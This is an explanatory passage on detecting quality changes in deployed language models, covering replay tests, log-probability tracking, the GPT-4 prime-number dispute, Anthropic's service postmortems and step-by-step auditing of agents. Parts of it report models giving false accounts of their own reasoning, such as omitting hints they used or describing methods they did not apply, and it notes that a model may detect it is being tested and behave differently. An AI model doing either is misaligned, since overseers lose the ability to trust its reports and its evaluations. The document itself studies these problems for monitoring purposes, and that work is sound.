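A replay test keeps π fixed by sending the same saved prompts at intervals. If the replies change by more than the usual variation between runs, the cause must be in P(y|x), which covers the model, its settings and the servers that run it. If the replayed replies stay the same while replies to patients get worse, the patients' messages have probably changed, although the right answers may also have changed, for instance if the hospital has moved its clinic.

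If the old model is still available, the hospital can run both sets of messages through both models. Some made-up error rates:

| | March messages | June messages |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 8% | 11% |
| June model | 10% | 16% |

The error doubled from 8% to 16%. Averaging over the two orders, as in the earlier Shapley calculation, attributes 4.5 points to the messages and 3.5 to the model. Without the March model, the hospital could fill in only the bottom row and the March figure it already had. Providers retire old versions. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that OpenAI kept its dated snapshots for only a few months.

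Researchers were already replaying questions to ChatGPT daily and monthly in *ChatLog* (2023). Scoring every answer is expensive, however, and many changes can be detected without it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from two sources and compare them with MMD. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

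κ(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}.

If each word is a token, "take two tablets daily" and "take one tablet daily" match in two positions. "Please take two tablets daily" gives the same advice as the first phrase but matches it in no position, because the added word moves every other word along by one. The test therefore detects changes in wording but can't show whether they matter.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, its median detection rate was 77% for models that somebody had compressed or watermarked. It also detected training on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so a change made for one purpose can show up elsewhere. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Eleven differed, where a test at the 5% level would flag one or two by chance. (If a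 trusted copy of the model is available, there is another method. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that ranks each answer from the service among about 100 from the copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly.)

A cheaper test uses the model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of the chances it gives to each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in return. Even with an unchanged model these numbers fluctuate, because they depend on which other requests a server is processing and on which machine handles the request. So the researchers repeat the request, average the log-probability of each token, and compute

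S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|.

A permutation test then gives the p-value. On small open models, the method distinguished slightly altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test and 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly testing with the method would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

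Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services every hour for over four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 services, a rate of 2.2 per service per year. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these were real. The method does not identify the source of a change or show whether answers got worse, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the log-probabilities it needs. It is most useful as a cheap check that triggers a larger replay with scored answers.

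### A test that contained only primes

In the best-known replay test, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes and the June version 2.4%.

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They ran the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and the result reversed because the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that the default answer had changed and that both versions were equally poor at the task.

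In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own:

| Test | March | June | Always answering "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | 50% |

The June version still seems to give a fixed answer. But the March version's 84% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the claim that it called nearly every number prime. If it again recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites.

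The choice of composites may explain the difference. Kapoor and Narayanan used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that no number had an obvious divisor. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are divisible by 2 or 5, as their last digit shows. Their paper also includes answers in which the March version correctly rejected such numbers. A model that checked only for obvious divisors and called everything else prime would roughly reproduce both sets of results.

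On that reading, the June version had got worse, but by much less than the original figures suggested. Chen and colleagues had asked for step-by-step working, but the June version mostly just answered "No". Its answers averaged about four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. When they didn't ask for working, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point fall on the balanced test is associated with the missing working.

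Kapoor and Narayanan describe this as a change in behaviour, not capability. Later training can suppress an ability that the model still has, and a different prompt might bring it back. This distinction matters for judging the model, but a hospital whose prompts depended on the written steps would get worse answers until somebody rewrote the prompts. The study's code-writing results were similarly ambiguous. The June version put extra text around its code, so even correct code could fail to run as delivered. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the test checked only whether the code ran. In the revised paper, the code also has to pass unit tests, which check that it does what it should.

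### The same model on faulty servers

Replies can get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three faults in the systems that run them:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
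- A new version of the code that selects tokens exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

The routing error affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

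Even a good replay test could have missed the early stage. Suppose 10% of answers are normally wrong, but 30% are wrong on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall error rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that would take over 200,000 scored answers by the audit formula given earlier. With 16% affected, the rate rises by 3.2 points, and about 600 answers would be enough. Testers would need far fewer answers if they recorded which server handled each one and compared the servers. If a tester's requests all went to the same server, either none or almost all of them would be affected.

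Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous evaluation on its live systems. This is the company's own account, including its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

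Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in the programming tool built around the model, not to the model or the servers. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning, another accidentally deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a third added an instruction to be brief, with at most 25 words between actions. The service that sends prompts directly to the model was unaffected, so replaying prompts through it would not have revealed the problem. The hospital should therefore run its replay through its own product as well as through the provider's service. If only the product's answers have changed, the cause is probably in the hospital's instructions, documents or software.

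### Answers that depend on sentence structure

Language models can learn shortcuts from the form of a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Where is Paris located?", whose answer is "France". If a model also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning, it may be responding to the sentence's structure.

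To create this shortcut deliberately, the researchers trained OLMo 2, an open family of models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each subject, such as countries or musical genres, had its own sentence structure. They then tested facts in their usual structure and in one borrowed from another subject. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was:

| Change to the wording | Usual structure | Borrowed structure |
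|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, but moving a fact into another subject's structure cut the score by more than half. Random words in the right structure also ruined the answer, so the model wasn't relying on structure alone. Larger models handled rewording better. Paraphrases in the usual subject lowered the smallest model's score from 0.93 to 0.53 and the largest model's only from 0.94 to 0.84. Larger models did not do better when a fact was moved into another subject's structure.

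The evidence about models already in use is weaker. In judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on prompts reworded with synonyms when their structure was familiar and 0.36 when it was unfamiliar. GPT-4o mini scored 1.00 and 0.44. But the researchers didn't know which structures these models had trained on, so they counted a structure as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Some of the gap follows from that choice, because a model that gets a prompt wrong is likely to get it wrong again after a small rewording, whether the reason is the prompt's structure, its vocabulary or the difficulty of the tweet.

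Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that the models had trained on the data in question. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both conditions. They did not test reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The study is good evidence that training can produce this shortcut, but it tells us little about how often current models use it.

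### Edits, stated reasons and internal features

An engineer who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer can edit the prompt, ask the model, or look inside it.

Editing the prompt tests reliance directly, as with the tokens on X-rays, but outputs vary randomly, so one changed answer proves little. The engineer has to run each version many times and compare the rates. Anthropic did this in April 2026 by removing lines from its system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. In one test, the instruction to be brief lowered performance by 3% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Several weeks of earlier testing had found no harm. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, detecting a fall to 77% takes about 1,100 tasks, so a small set of tests can easily miss it.

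It is also hard to change one property of a text without changing others. Changing a patient's name from Maria to John to test for the effect of sex may also change the nationality that the name suggests, and a paraphrase alters length, vocabulary and structure together. Using several different edits of the same property gives a better test of whether the model responds to it than using one.

A model's own explanation is easy to obtain, but it can describe work that the model didn't do. In the prime-number study, GPT-4 listed every prime it would need to divide by, then said that none of them divided the number, without showing any of the divisions. Kapoor and Narayanan interpreted this as pretending to run the procedure, although they admit that the line between pretending to run it and running it is unclear.

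Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models' stated reasons by editing their inputs. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. Both models are now old, and later ones may differ. But the absence of a cue from a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the cue had no effect, though a cue that is mentioned is at least worth testing with an edit.

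The third approach looks for *internal features*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable ideas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Texas were active while it produced the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They also found that the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it did this, it described the school method of carrying the one.

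This is an intervention test inside the model, and it can reveal a step that no edit to the prompt would isolate. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The test also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a model doesn't have. Of the three approaches, editing prompts is the only one that most users can carry out and that can show that a cue made a difference.

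### Test prompts and real prompts

Moving from test prompts to real ones is a distribution shift, so even an accurate test can mislead. Test prompts tend to be short, tidy and complete, whereas patients write long messages, leave things out and change the subject. Weighting the test results to match real use helps only if the tests contain every kind of message that patients send. The software can differ too. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic missed the faults in Claude Code partly because its staff were using different builds from the public. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which Rao and colleagues note has happened in some instances. If it then behaves differently, reweighting can't correct the results, because its response to the same request depends on whether the request looks like a test. The hospital can check for this by rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary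 messages and comparing the answers, or by scoring a sample of real conversations where privacy rules allow.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts in a series of steps, using software tools and reading the results of each step before choosing the next. Its earlier choices become part of its later inputs. If the hospital's agent opens the wrong patient's record at step 2, every document it reads afterwards is about the wrong person. A monitor that compares inputs might report a shift at step 5, even though the patients haven't changed and the model may be handling step 5 well.

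A bug in Claude Code that deleted earlier reasoning shows how such errors build up. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Because the bug occurred only after a long pause, code reviews and automated tests missed it, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

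Small changes in a model can have large effects over many steps. Stella Laurenzo, a user whose audit of Claude Code InfoQ describes, analysed 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 uses of tools, or about 34 per session. If each of 34 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 71% of the time. At 2% per step, it succeeds 50% of the time. A one-point change that a test of single steps would probably miss has cost 21 points. (The assumption is harsh, since agents often notice and repair their mistakes, but some mistakes make later ones more likely.)

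Laurenzo found that the tool had moved from researching a problem before changing any code to editing straight away. Checking only the final answers might have missed this. Naveed and colleagues argue for monitoring the whole sequence of steps for similar reasons, since an agent can repeat itself, call tools it doesn't need, or reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. But an audit of past sessions can't separate a change in the tool from a change in what people asked of it. Anthropic's account supports part of Laurenzo's but, as InfoQ notes, does not verify every claim.

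Replay can separate the two, and engineers can replay an agent's task in two ways. They can give the model a recorded history up to some step, including the tool results, and ask only for the next action. This holds the inputs fixed, so any change in the action comes from the model or its software, but it doesn't show how errors accumulate across steps. Or they can restart the whole task in a copy of the original environment and let the agent run to the end. This lets errors accumulate as they normally would, but it doesn't show where a failure began.

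To find the step responsible for a failure, engineers can correct one early step in a failed run and let the agent continue from there several times, then do the same from the uncorrected step for comparison. If the agent succeeds in 80% of the corrected runs and 20% of the others, that step accounts for most of the failures, even if the visible error came much later.
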